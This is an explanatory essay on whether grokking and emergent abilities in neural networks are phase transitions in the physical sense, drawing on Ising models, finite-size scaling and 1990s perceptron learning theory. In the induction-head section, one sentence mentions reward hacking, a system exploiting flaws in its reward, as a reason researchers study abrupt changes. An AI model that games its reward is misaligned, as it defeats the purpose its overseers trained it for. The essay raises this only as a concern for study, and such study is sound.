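# Are grokking and emergent abilities phase transitions in the physical sense?

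## What a phase transition is, and what grokking and emergent abilities are

In grokking, a neural network begins to generalize to held-out data long after it has fitted its training data. An emergent ability is one at which smaller models perform near chance and larger models perform well above it. Both changes look sudden, and machine learning researchers often call them phase transitions, the physicists' term for changes such as water freezing or heated iron losing its magnetism. In physics, a phase transition is a singularity, a point at which some quantity jumps or its rate of change becomes infinite. Physicists have tests that distinguish a singularity from a curve that is only steep. Whether a neural network passes them depends on what one measures and which quantity one lets grow.

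### Why a finite system has no true singularity

The usual starting point is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of N spins. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1), neighbours have lower energy when they point the same way, and a magnetic field h lowers the energy of spins that point along it. At temperature T, a configuration with energy E has probability e^(−E/T)/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations. The free energy is −T ln Z, and its derivatives give measurable averages such as the magnetization, the mean value of the spins.

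If N is finite, the partition function Z is a sum of finitely many exponentials, each positive and smooth in temperature and field. The sum is therefore positive and smooth, which makes its logarithm smooth too. Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* that, as a result, no finite Ising model can have a phase transition, and neither can any other statistical system in which everything is finite. A sum of infinitely many smooth terms need not be smooth. True singularities can appear only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of interacting parts goes to infinity. Physicists took a while to accept this. At a meeting in 1937, the audience could not agree on whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Kramers, put the question to a vote.

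A bucket of water still freezes, even though it holds a finite number of molecules, about 10^25, and its free energy is therefore strictly smooth. Near 0 °C, the slope of the free energy against temperature changes so abruptly that it can be treated as a jump. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, treats the infinite system as a method for finding such points. Whether a transition requires an infinite system is open to some dispute. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) concedes that the argument against finite transitions rests on widely applicable assumptions and is not a rigorous theorem, and some physicists have tried to build a theory of transitions in finite systems. The difference between an abrupt change and a true jump hardly matters for 10^25 molecules, but it matters a good deal for a small neural network with a few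 hundred thousand parameters.

### First-order and continuous transitions

A control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies to drive a system through a transition, such as temperature or a magnetic field. An order parameter is a measured quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases, such as the magnetization of a magnet or the density of water and steam.

The same magnet can show two types of transition. Below a critical temperature Tc, the spins align even without a field, and if the field sweeps through zero, the magnetization jumps from one sign to the other. A transition with such a jump is first-order. If the field stays at zero and the temperature rises instead, the magnetization shrinks to zero at Tc without a jump. This is a continuous transition, also called second-order or critical. Hohm defines both types by the free energy per spin. Its first derivative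 does not exist at a first-order transition, while at a second-order transition the first derivative exists but the second does not.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains phase transitions to machine-learning readers through the probability distribution of the order parameter. In a large system, the probability that the order parameter has the value m is roughly e^(−N·S(m)), where the function S does not grow with N. Because N is large, nearly all the probability is concentrated at the lowest point of S. At a first-order transition, S has two separate valleys, and the control parameter changes which is deeper. Since N multiplies S, even a slight change in their relative depth moves almost all the probability from one valley to the other. When the valleys are equally deep, the two phases coexist, like ice and water at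 0 °C. At a continuous transition, a single valley flattens and then splits, so m moves away from its old value gradually while its fluctuations grow very large.

A valley that is no longer the deepest remains for a while as a metastable state, separated from the deepest valley by a barrier. Mean-field theory, which replaces the neighbours of each spin by their average, gives a simple equation for the magnet, m = tanh(h + (Tc/T)·m), where m is the magnetization and h is the field in units of the temperature. At half the critical temperature and zero field, it has two stable solutions, m = 0.96 and m = −0.96. If the spins start out pointing down in a negative field and the field is raised slowly, the downward solution persists past zero, although the upward one now has the lower free energy. It disappears only at h = 0.53, which is called its spinodal. When the field is lowered again, the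 upward state persists until h = −0.53. Between these two fields, the magnetization depends on whether the field was raised or lowered to get there, which is called hysteresis. In a finite magnet, random fluctuations eventually carry the spins over the barrier, so the hysteresis loop is narrower when the field changes more slowly.

Close to Tc the equation also gives critical exponents, the powers with which quantities vanish or diverge. At zero field the magnetization m is 0.17 at 1 percent below Tc and 0.34 at 4 percent below. It doubles when the distance from Tc quadruples, so it vanishes as that distance to the power 1/2. The susceptibility, N times the variance of m, measures how much the order parameter fluctuates. In equilibrium it equals the slope of the magnetization against the field. Its mean-field value is 11 at 10 percent above Tc and 101 at 1 percent above, and it grows without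 bound as the temperature approaches Tc. Real magnets have somewhat different exponents, but very different materials can share the same ones because, as *Scaling behaviors at quantum and classical first-order transitions* (Pelissetto and Vicari, 2023) explains, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated diverges at a continuous transition and most microscopic details stop mattering.

The mean-field equation above has a transition for any number of spins, and Kadanoff calls its prediction of a transition in a small system "a grave failure" of the theory. A mean-field derivation is therefore evidence for a phase transition only if it comes with a limit in which replacing the neighbours by their average becomes exact.

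### Locked spins, independent spins and a chain

Take N spins at temperature 1 and lock them together, so that all of them point up or all of them point down. The block has energy −Nh in the first position and +Nh in the other, and its mean magnetization is

(e^(Nh) − e^(−Nh)) / (e^(Nh) + e^(−Nh)) = tanh(Nh).

As the field h rises, the magnetization climbs from −1 to +1, completing 10 percent of the climb at −0.8 and 90 percent at +0.8. Since tanh(1.1) is about 0.8, Nh goes from −1.1 to 1.1 between those two points, which is a width of about 2.2/N in h. That width is 0.22 for N = 10 and 0.0022 for N = 1,000. The curve is smooth for every finite N and approaches a step as N grows.

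If the N spins don't interact, each responds to the field independently, so the mean magnetization is tanh(h) and the width is 2.2 at every N. Physicists call such a change a crossover. It may be fast, but it stays smooth however large the system is.

Only changing N distinguishes the two cases, because a single curve can fit both. For example, a rise of width 0.22 fits ten locked spins, but it also fits any number of independent spins that each respond ten times as strongly to the field, since both curves are tanh(10h).

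Even then, a narrow range of sizes can be misleading. Kadanoff explains that a chain in which each spin interacts only with its neighbours has no ordered phase, because thermal fluctuations break the alignment at some points at any temperature above absolute zero. If the coupling is strong, though, breaks are rare, and a short chain behaves almost as if all its spins were locked together. The table gives the susceptibility at zero field for a chain with free ends, in which two neighbours are about 55 times as likely to point the same way as to point opposite ways.

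| Number of spins | Locked | Chain | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 54 | 1 |

With ten spins, the spins in the chain look locked together. With a thousand, the chain's susceptibility has almost stopped growing as spins are added, and it never exceeds 54.6. The chain therefore has a crossover, but someone who stopped at N = 20 could easily have mistaken it for a phase transition.

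### Finite-size scaling and the Binder cumulant

Finite-size scaling is the practice of inferring what happens in the infinite system from how a transition sharpens as size grows. For the locked spins it takes one step: plot the magnetization against Nh instead of h, and the curves for all sizes fall on top of each other. At a continuous transition in a system of side L, the corresponding law is

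m = L^(−β/ν) · F((T − Tc) · L^(1/ν)),

with a single function F for all sizes. Here β is the exponent with which the order parameter vanishes and ν the exponent with which the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated, diverges. The peak of the susceptibility grows as L^(γ/ν), where γ is the susceptibility's own exponent.

At a first-order transition, the peak grows in proportion to the volume, as it does for the locked spins. Borgs, Rakow and Kappler tested this and related predictions in *The crossover from first to second-order finite-size scaling* by simulating a two-dimensional magnet on squares with sides of 4 to 30 spins. They expected the simple laws to hold only when the side was perhaps five to ten times the correlation length. At their highest temperature the correlation length was 13.5, so even the largest square was far smaller than that.

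Locating the transition point calls for another quantity. The Binder cumulant is a ratio of moments of the order parameter,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets stand for averages. For locked spins in zero field m² always equals 1, so U is 2/3 whatever the size. For independent spins U is 2/(3N), which is 0.067 for ten spins and 0.00067 for a thousand. A bell-shaped distribution centred on zero has U = 0, and two equal, sharp peaks at opposite values have U = 2/3.

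If a magnet goes through a transition as a control parameter takes its spins from nearly independent to nearly locked, larger magnets have a lower U than smaller ones on the disordered side and a higher U on the ordered side. The curves for different sizes therefore cross close to the transition point. In the chain, U falls towards zero with size at every temperature above absolute zero, so the curves do not cross. Using the crossing to locate a transition is popular because it requires no prior knowledge of the exponents. According to Borgs and colleagues, the value that U approaches in a large system also depends on the type of transition. In their magnet, it is 2/3 at the first-order transition and smaller, but still above zero, at the continuous one.

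*Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), which applies the cumulant to spin models from quantum computing, describes a pronounced minimum in U near a first-order transition where an ordered and a disordered phase coexist. There is no such minimum at a second-order transition. The minimum comes from the mixture of phases. For example, if the order parameter is zero nine times out of ten and has a fixed non-zero value the tenth time, U = 1 − 10/3, or about −2.3.

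### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as addition and division modulo a prime.

Modular addition has since become the standard task. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 97, for instance, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are p² input pairs, or 9,409 for p = 97. Experimenters train the network on a random fraction of these pairs and test it on the rest. Each number is a separate symbol, so the network can only learn how the numbers are related, such as that 13 comes after 12, from the training equations. Most experiments also use weight decay, which steadily pulls all the network's weights towards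 zero.

The best-known result of Power and colleagues is a training curve, a plot of accuracy or loss against training steps, for division modulo 97. Half of the equations were in the training set, and in this case there was no weight decay. Accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations hardly improved until step 100,000 and reached the same level only around step 1,000,000.

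The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For a table built from the 120 permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent makes it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves stay close together and there is little or no grokking. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. The network failed to generalize on some tables, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where even 95 percent of the entries was not enough within the allotted steps.

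Rubin and colleagues point out that researchers usually describe grokking as an event in time, although it also occurs as a function of the number of training examples. A learning curve plots generalization error against the number of examples, unlike a training curve, which plots it against training steps. The fraction of data trained on is a control parameter in the physicists' sense, and the number of elapsed steps is not, because an experimenter can set a control parameter and hold it fixed while the system settles.

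### Emergent abilities of language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. The paper measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a set of problems with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2·10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, and performance rose above chance only with Google's PaLM at 540 billion.

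These thresholds are specific to the models of the time. Wei and colleagues warned that an ability might appear at a smaller scale with better training data. They also noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, an objection that later became central to a debate.

Their article uses the term phase transition for a dramatic change in behaviour that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems". This definition requires neither a singularity nor an infinite limit, so a system with only a crossover can satisfy it. Plots of emergent abilities also differ from those of the magnet, where the field is on the horizontal axis and each curve has a different N. Here size is the control parameter on the horizontal axis, so there is no other size whose increase could sharpen the rise, unless somebody specifies one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,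 therefore asks that any claim of emergence specify the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule, because it makes sense to ask what the curves converge to only once these are fixed.

### The tests

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, who report evidence against a smooth crossover in modular addition, arrange the physicists' tests as a chain that can break at any link. With hysteresis added as a sign of a first-order transition, the tests are these:

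1. A size variable. Some quantity must make the same system larger while everything else stays fixed. For spins it is N; for networks the candidates include the prime p, the width of the layers and the dimension of the input.
2. An order parameter. Some measured quantity must take clearly different values on the two sides of the supposed transition.
3. Sharpening with size. The change in the order parameter must become narrower as the system grows, and must not level off as it does in the chain.
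4. A shared transition point. Curves for different sizes, for example of the Binder cumulant, must cross near the same value of the control parameter.
5. Diverging fluctuations. The peak of the susceptibility must keep growing with size. In place of a thermal ensemble, researchers usually measure the spread across a seed ensemble, a set of training runs that differ in their random initialization and sometimes in the data split.
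6. Coexistence or hysteresis. A first-order transition should produce two separate groups of outcomes at the same setting of the control parameter, or a final state that depends on the direction from which the control parameter came. A continuous transition produces neither.

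## What a single steep training curve can show

Papers that call a sudden change in training a phase transition often show training curves for networks of only one size, so readers can't tell whether the change gets sharper in larger networks. Researchers who use the term this way usually mean something looser than a physicist would.

### What researchers mean by a phase change

One influential example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token (a word or part of one) of a text than at the 50th. Until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. By 5 billion tokens it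 was about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window. These components find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", for example, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" occurs. The training loss also has a small bump in this window, the only place where its curve is not convex.

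Olsson and colleagues call all this "the phase change" because it is abrupt and shows up both in the overall loss and in individual components. They suggest that it is perhaps analogous to melting ice, but they don't claim a singularity. Their models had up to 13 billion parameters, and in-context learning improved by about the same amount at many sizes, except in single-layer models, which never formed induction heads. The change is therefore general, but a physicist would also want to know whether the window, which spans a doubling of the training data, narrows in larger models.

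In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean a model acquiring a specific capability over a fairly brief period of training. In this sense, phase transitions also occur without grokking. When they trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. The curve had several small bumps because the network learned different digits of the answer at different times. The same kind of network grokked when it had only 700 training examples.

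The word "phase" is also used for regions of hyperparameter space. Liu and colleagues computed phase diagrams in 2022 that show four "phases" of learning as settings such as the learning rate and weight decay vary. If training and validation accuracy both pass 90 percent within 100,000 steps, the run counts as "comprehension" when they do so less than 1,000 steps apart and as "grokking" otherwise. If only training accuracy passes 90 percent, the phase is "memorization", and if neither does, it is "confusion". A delay of 999 steps therefore falls in a different phase from a delay of 1,001. In a physical phase diagram, a line between two phases marks a singularity or a jump, whereas the line between comprehension and grokking marks a chosen cutoff and would move if someone chose 2,000 steps instead.

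More recent papers call a wide range of changes phase transitions. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a network that learns XOR, a function with only four input patterns. The network is trained and evaluated on the same four, so it can't show delayed generalization, and the paper describes the result as an abrupt learning transition instead. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks correct and incorrect words in a model's output. Counts of correct words at first scatter about as much as random counts would and later scatter less, while the scatter of incorrect words changes in the opposite direction. The paper interprets this as crossing a critical threshold and appeals to the first-order theory of Rubin and colleagues, although that theory is about two-layer networks.

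### No built-in limit, and a weak order parameter

Zhao objects that grokking experiments usually have no built-in thermodynamic limit. On this view, the term "phase transition" is useful only if it comes with a measured quantity that changes more sharply as network width, data or compute grows. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) likewise calls for well-defined order parameters and finite-size analysis.

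How steep a training curve looks depends partly on the axis. In the best-known run of Power and colleagues, the climb from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 looks like a late jump on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it would take up nine-tenths of the plot's width.

A curve can also be steep in a system with few parts. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden changes are inherent to circuits whose components are useful only together. An induction head, for instance, needs a head in an earlier layer to pass on information about the previous token. Neither head helps much alone, but as one improves, the gradient that improves the other grows.

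The simplest version of this has two weights, u and v, whose product x = uv should be 1. If both start at the same small value and gradient descent reduces the error (1 − uv)²/2, the product obeys

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x).

With both weights starting at 0.01, x is still only 0.3 percent at time 1.75, then reaches 10 percent at 3.5 and 90 percent at 5.7. The curve looks like a plateau followed by a jump, even though the system consists of only two numbers. With both weights starting at 0.0001, the rise from 10 to 90 percent comes later, between times 8.1 and 10.3, but takes just as long. The rise gets shorter relative to the wait as the starting weights shrink, so the curve approaches a step in the limit of small starting weights, not of many interacting parts.

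Accuracy is the usual order parameter, but Zhao considers it a weak one because it is also the quantity that needs explaining. Accuracy counts an answer as correct only when the right option has the highest score. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while one wrong answer stays slightly more probable. Accuracy remains at zero, and a small further improvement could then raise it to 100 percent, a jump that would come from the scoring rule. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, however, test loss also drops suddenly, so scoring thresholds can't fully explain grokking. Zhao would prefer a measure of the mechanism inside the network, such as how closely its features match the structure of the task.

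### Fourier progress measures

For modular addition, such a measure exists. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. It does this at five frequencies k out of a possible 56. For each candidate answer c, it adds up terms of the form

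cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

If c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. For any other c, they largely cancel.

The researchers turned this into two progress measures, which change more smoothly than accuracy and track the mechanism behind it. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it performed. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, which shows how much the network still depends on memorization.

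The network memorized the training data in the first 1,400 steps. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss both stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already building the circuit that generalizes. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

These measures are better candidates for an order parameter than accuracy because they are tied to a known mechanism. But they rely on key frequencies that are known only at the end of training and differ between runs. Models trained from four other seeds used three or four frequencies each. Nanda and colleagues suggest getting around this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value.

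They also tried other primes, although not to test whether the change sharpens. With 30 percent of the pairs and the same weight decay, networks never generalized for p = 53 (about 840 examples), grokked for p = 109, and generalized immediately for p = 401 (about 48,000 examples). For p = 401, networks failed to generalize with 10 percent of the pairs but generalized immediately with 20 percent, whereas for p = 113, 20 percent was not enough even after 40,000 steps. The fraction of data needed seems to fall as p rises, so a comparison of different primes at one fixed fraction may include networks on both sides of the threshold.

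### Synergy between neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for an order parameter that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They used the O-information, which for n variables Z₁, …, Zₙ is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)],

where H is the entropy. If three variables are copies of one coin toss, Ω is +1 bit, and the system is redundant. If two variables are independent coin tosses and the third records whether they match, Ω is −1 bit. No two of these variables carry any information about each other, but any two determine the third, which is called synergy.

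The network had 250 hidden neurons and trained on 40 percent of the pairs for p = 97, with five seeds per setting. Clauw and colleagues grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched all combinations of clusters for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With strong weight decay, synergy peaked early in training and then fell. With weak weight decay, it rose, dropped and rose again before the network generalized. When weight decay was so strong that the network never grokked, synergy stayed lower. They suggest that an early peak might predict grokking, but say that this needs more models and statistical tests.

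Synergy fell while test accuracy was rising, so it is better at marking the change from memorization to generalization than at distinguishing the two states. In that respect it is more like a susceptibility than an order parameter. The experiments used a single width, so they don't show whether the synergy peak grows with network size. Clauw and colleagues list varying width and depth as future work.

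They also trained the most synergistic parts of the network with all other neurons set to zero. These parts could generalize, which is some evidence that they matter. But in the networks with the clearest synergy peak, the remaining neurons performed similarly when trained alone.

### Entanglement in tensor networks

Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning*, took an order parameter from quantum physics. Their classifier was a matrix product state, a chain of small tensors with one site for each input feature. It has the same mathematical form as the state of a chain of quantum two-level systems. The entanglement entropy measures how strongly the two sides of a cut in the chain are linked. In a random chain it follows a volume law, meaning that it grows in proportion to the distance from the cut to the nearer end,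 up to a ceiling.

When the classifier learned to distinguish pictures of dresses from sneakers, accuracy on new pictures jumped after about 60 sweeps through the chain, and entropy dropped sharply at about the same time. Accuracy eventually reached 88 percent. Pomarico and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognize liver cancer from 20 groups of genes. Entropy grew roughly in proportion to distance at the start of training, but only as distance to a power between 0.5 and 0.77 by the end.

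All 20 classifiers went through this change, but just under 60 percent generalized well enough to count as grokking. The entropy therefore doesn't distinguish networks that generalize from those that don't. In two of the groups, the entropy in the middle of the chain ended up higher than in the random initial state. In one of these groups, accuracy on new samples improved at about the time training accuracy peaked, so there was no long delay between the two.

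The chains had between 23 and 48 sites. Each group contained different genes, so chains of different lengths were different classification problems, not different sizes of the same system.

### Why smooth progress does not settle the matter

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking arises from gradual amplification of a mechanism "rather than being a sudden shift". This is compatible with a phase transition, because a finite system changes smoothly even if its infinite version has a true jump. A first-order transition can also happen gradually over time. Freezing is first-order, but water in a freezer turns to ice little by little, and the fraction of ice is a good progress measure.

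Smooth progress is not evidence for a transition either. Barak and colleagues introduced the idea of progress measures in 2022 with parity tasks, in which a network must determine whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1 without being told which bits count. A single bit reveals almost nothing about the answer. As Zhao explains, the network can accumulate many weak correlations with the target during training while accuracy stays flat, until its last layer can use them. A crossover could produce the same curves, and ruling it out would require varying a size, such as the number of input bits.

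Bi and colleagues follow a spectral order parameter across several sizes and argue that delayed generalization and a sharp reorganization need not imply a transition of any particular order.

### The case for the loose usage

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, can reply that they use "phase change" to mark a reorganization worth investigating. Most abilities would not show up in a loss averaged over many thousands of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues took a bump in that average as a sign of a widespread change and used it to decide where in training to look for a mechanism.

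To test the mechanism, they then altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, and almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models, their evidence is mostly correlational. They also studied the change closely for safety reasons, because undesired behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, might appear just as abruptly.

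*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how induction heads form, partly because they appear at the same time as the phase change in the loss. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained models on sequences in which each token depends on the one before. The models first gave all tokens equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens, and then changed rapidly to the correct solution, which uses pairs of tokens. The paper found evidence that the simpler single-token solution delays the correct one.

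These findings would hold even if every change were a crossover, so using "phase transition" loosely does no harm as long as nobody infers a singularity from it. But the loose use of the term also provides no way to predict a change. Nanda and colleagues could follow the circuit for thousands of steps before the network generalized, but they write that they lack "a general notion of criticality" for predicting when that would happen.

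## Discontinuous learning curves in the statistical mechanics of the 1990s

About thirty years before researchers described grokking, physicists calculated how many examples certain simple networks need before they suddenly generalize. In the limit of infinite network size, the generalization error drops discontinuously at that number, so this is a first-order transition in the strict sense.

### The teacher, the student and their overlap

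The simplest of these networks is the perceptron. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, labels P random inputs, and a second, the student, has to find weights that reproduce the labels. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) traces the teacher-student setting to this problem. The setting guarantees that a perfect solution exists and lets physicists measure how far the student is from it.

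That measure is the overlap

R = (B₁W₁ + … + B_N W_N) / N,

where B stands for the teacher's weights and W for the student's. Suppose that all weights are +1 or −1. A student that has 79 percent of them right and 21 percent wrong then has an overlap of 0.58. Guessing gives an overlap near 0, and a perfect copy of the teacher has an overlap of 1.

The overlap also determines the generalization error. Each perceptron divides the space of inputs with a plane, and the two disagree about an input that lies between their planes. For inputs in random directions, the probability of this is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π, so

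ε = arccos(R) / π.

An overlap of 0 means an error of 50 percent, and an overlap of 0.58 means 30 percent.

The thermodynamic limit takes both P and N to infinity while keeping their ratio α = P/N fixed. If only N grew, the student would have to find ever more weights from the same few examples, and it would learn almost nothing. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, point out that experimenters also tend to think in such ratios, such as having twice or ten times as many examples as parameters. Here N is the size variable, α the control parameter and R the order parameter.

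### The calculation at high temperature

The physicists assumed that training is noisy and lasts long enough to reach thermal equilibrium. A student that gets E training examples wrong then has probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where the temperature T measures the noise. The calculation is easiest when T is very large. A single error barely changes this probability, so the student needs very many examples, and the outcome depends only on the ratio a = α/T. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) gives the result of this calculation, which goes back to Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby.

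Each training example multiplies a student's probability by e^(−1/T) if the student gets it wrong and by 1 if it gets it right. At high temperature, the average factor for a student with generalization error ε is about e^(−ε/T), so the αN examples in the training set together contribute a factor of about e^(−aNε), where a = α/T.

Many students have the same overlap, because different weights can be wrong. Their number is roughly e^(N·s(R)), where s is the entropy of a two-state system,

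s(R) = −((1 + R)/2)·ln((1 + R)/2) − ((1 − R)/2)·ln((1 − R)/2).

The total probability of the overlap R is therefore proportional to e^(−N·f(R)), with

f(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − s(R).

For large N, nearly all the probability is at the lowest point of f. The first term is lowest at R = 1, where the student matches the teacher, and the second is lowest at R = 0, where there are by far the most students.

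Setting the derivative of f to zero gives

a = π·√(1 − R²)·artanh(R).

The right-hand side is zero at R = 0, rises to a maximum of 2.08 at R = 0.83 and falls back to zero at R = 1. If a is below 2.08, the equation has two solutions. The one with the smaller overlap is a valley of f, and the other is the top of a barrier. If a is above 2.08, the equation has no solution and f slopes down all the way to R = 1.

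Perfect generalization, R = 1, is also a valley for every positive a. Just below it, at R = 1 − δ, the error term is about a·√(2δ)/π, which for small δ is larger than the entropy, about (δ/2)·ln(2/δ) + δ/2. For example, a student with one of 1,000 weights wrong makes errors on 2 percent of new inputs. At a = 1, such a student is e^(−20) times as probable as a perfect student, and there are only 1,000 such students, too few to offset that factor.

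The equilibrium state is the deeper of the two valleys. At R = 1 both terms vanish, so f = 0. The other valley starts far below zero, rises as a grows, and reaches zero at a ≈ 1.70, where R is 0.58. There the overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1 and the error drops from 30 percent to zero. The poorly generalizing state remains metastable up to its spinodal at a ≈ 2.08, where its error has fallen to 19 percent.

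At the transition, the barrier peaks at R = 0.96, where f is about 0.055, so states at the top are e^(−0.055N) times as probable as states in either valley. This ratio is about 1 in 250 for N = 100 and about 10^(−24) for N = 1,000. A student that changes one weight at a time must cross this barrier, so the time it needs grows exponentially with N. More data lowers the barrier, to about 0.018 at a = 1.9 and to zero at the spinodal.

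### Why continuous weights remove the jump

Now let the weights be real numbers, with the length of the weight vector fixed. The only change is in the entropy, which becomes

s(R) = ½·ln(1 − R²).

It goes to minus infinity at R = 1, because only a vanishing share of the possible students lies very close to the teacher. Perfect generalization is therefore no longer a valley at any finite a. Setting the derivative of f to zero now gives a single solution, with error

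ε = arctan(π/a) / π,

which declines smoothly and is close to 1/a when a is large.

The table compares the two cases. For binary weights it lists the error of both valleys.

| a = α/T | Binary weights, stable state | Binary weights, metastable state | Continuous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 0% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 0% | 36% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 0% | none | 29% |

Both cases have the same task, noise and infinite limit, so the limit alone does not produce a transition. The jump comes from a gap in the set of possible students. With binary weights, no possible student lies between the teacher and a student with one wrong weight.

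*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) extended this into a classification of learning curves. In smooth networks, which have continuous weights and smooth transfer functions, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Other networks can jump from poor to perfect generalization if the student can represent the teacher's rule exactly. The high-temperature theory agreed well with more exact calculations for perceptrons when the student could represent the rule, but generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve when the student could not.

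### Students that fit every example

At zero temperature, the student fits all its training examples if it can. Replacing each example by an average factor is then no longer exact, because the result depends on the particular examples drawn. Physicists handled this with the replica method, which computes the average of Zⁿ over all possible training sets for whole numbers n and extrapolates to n = 0. The extrapolation has no general mathematical justification.

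Using this method, Györgyi found in 1990 that a perceptron with binary weights jumps to perfect generalization at α ≈ 1.245. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung also found a discontinuous transition, and a range of training set sizes in which perfect generalization coexists with a metastable state. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the examples below the transition, while above it the typical problem has only one solution, the teacher itself. This is consistent with computer searches that checked every possible student with up to 32 weights, or about four billion students.

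Mathematicians and computer scientists could prove part of this by counting. A student with error ε survives all P examples with probability (1 − ε)^P, so the expected number of surviving students with overlap R is about

e^(N·[s(R) + α·ln(1 − ε)]).

Once the exponent is negative for every R below 1, only the teacher is left. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) first proved that this happens by α = 2.0821, which agrees to four decimals with the high-temperature spinodal. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowered the figure to 1.448 and showed that the expected number of survivors grows exponentially below that point, so this argument cannot lower the bound further. The actual transition can still occur at a smaller α, because a few unusual training sets with enormous numbers of survivors can dominate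 the expected number.

Haussler and colleagues used the same type of count to bound the whole learning curve, and they warn that a sudden drop in a bound does not imply a sudden drop in the error. However, their count shows that no surviving student is close to the teacher without being identical to it. At α = 1, for example, the formula above gives essentially no surviving students with errors between 0 and 8 percent. With fewer examples than weights, some students that differ from the teacher must survive, since P labels of +1 or −1 can tell apart at most 2^P of the 2^N students. With more than 1.448 examples per weight, none of these students survive. Somewhere between 1 and 1.448 examples per weight, the largest error among the surviving students must therefore drop to zero from 8 percent or more.

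Older bounds from statistical learning theory did not predict this. For the binary perceptron, they guarantee perfect learning only when the number of examples is of order N^(3/2), but a number proportional to N is enough.

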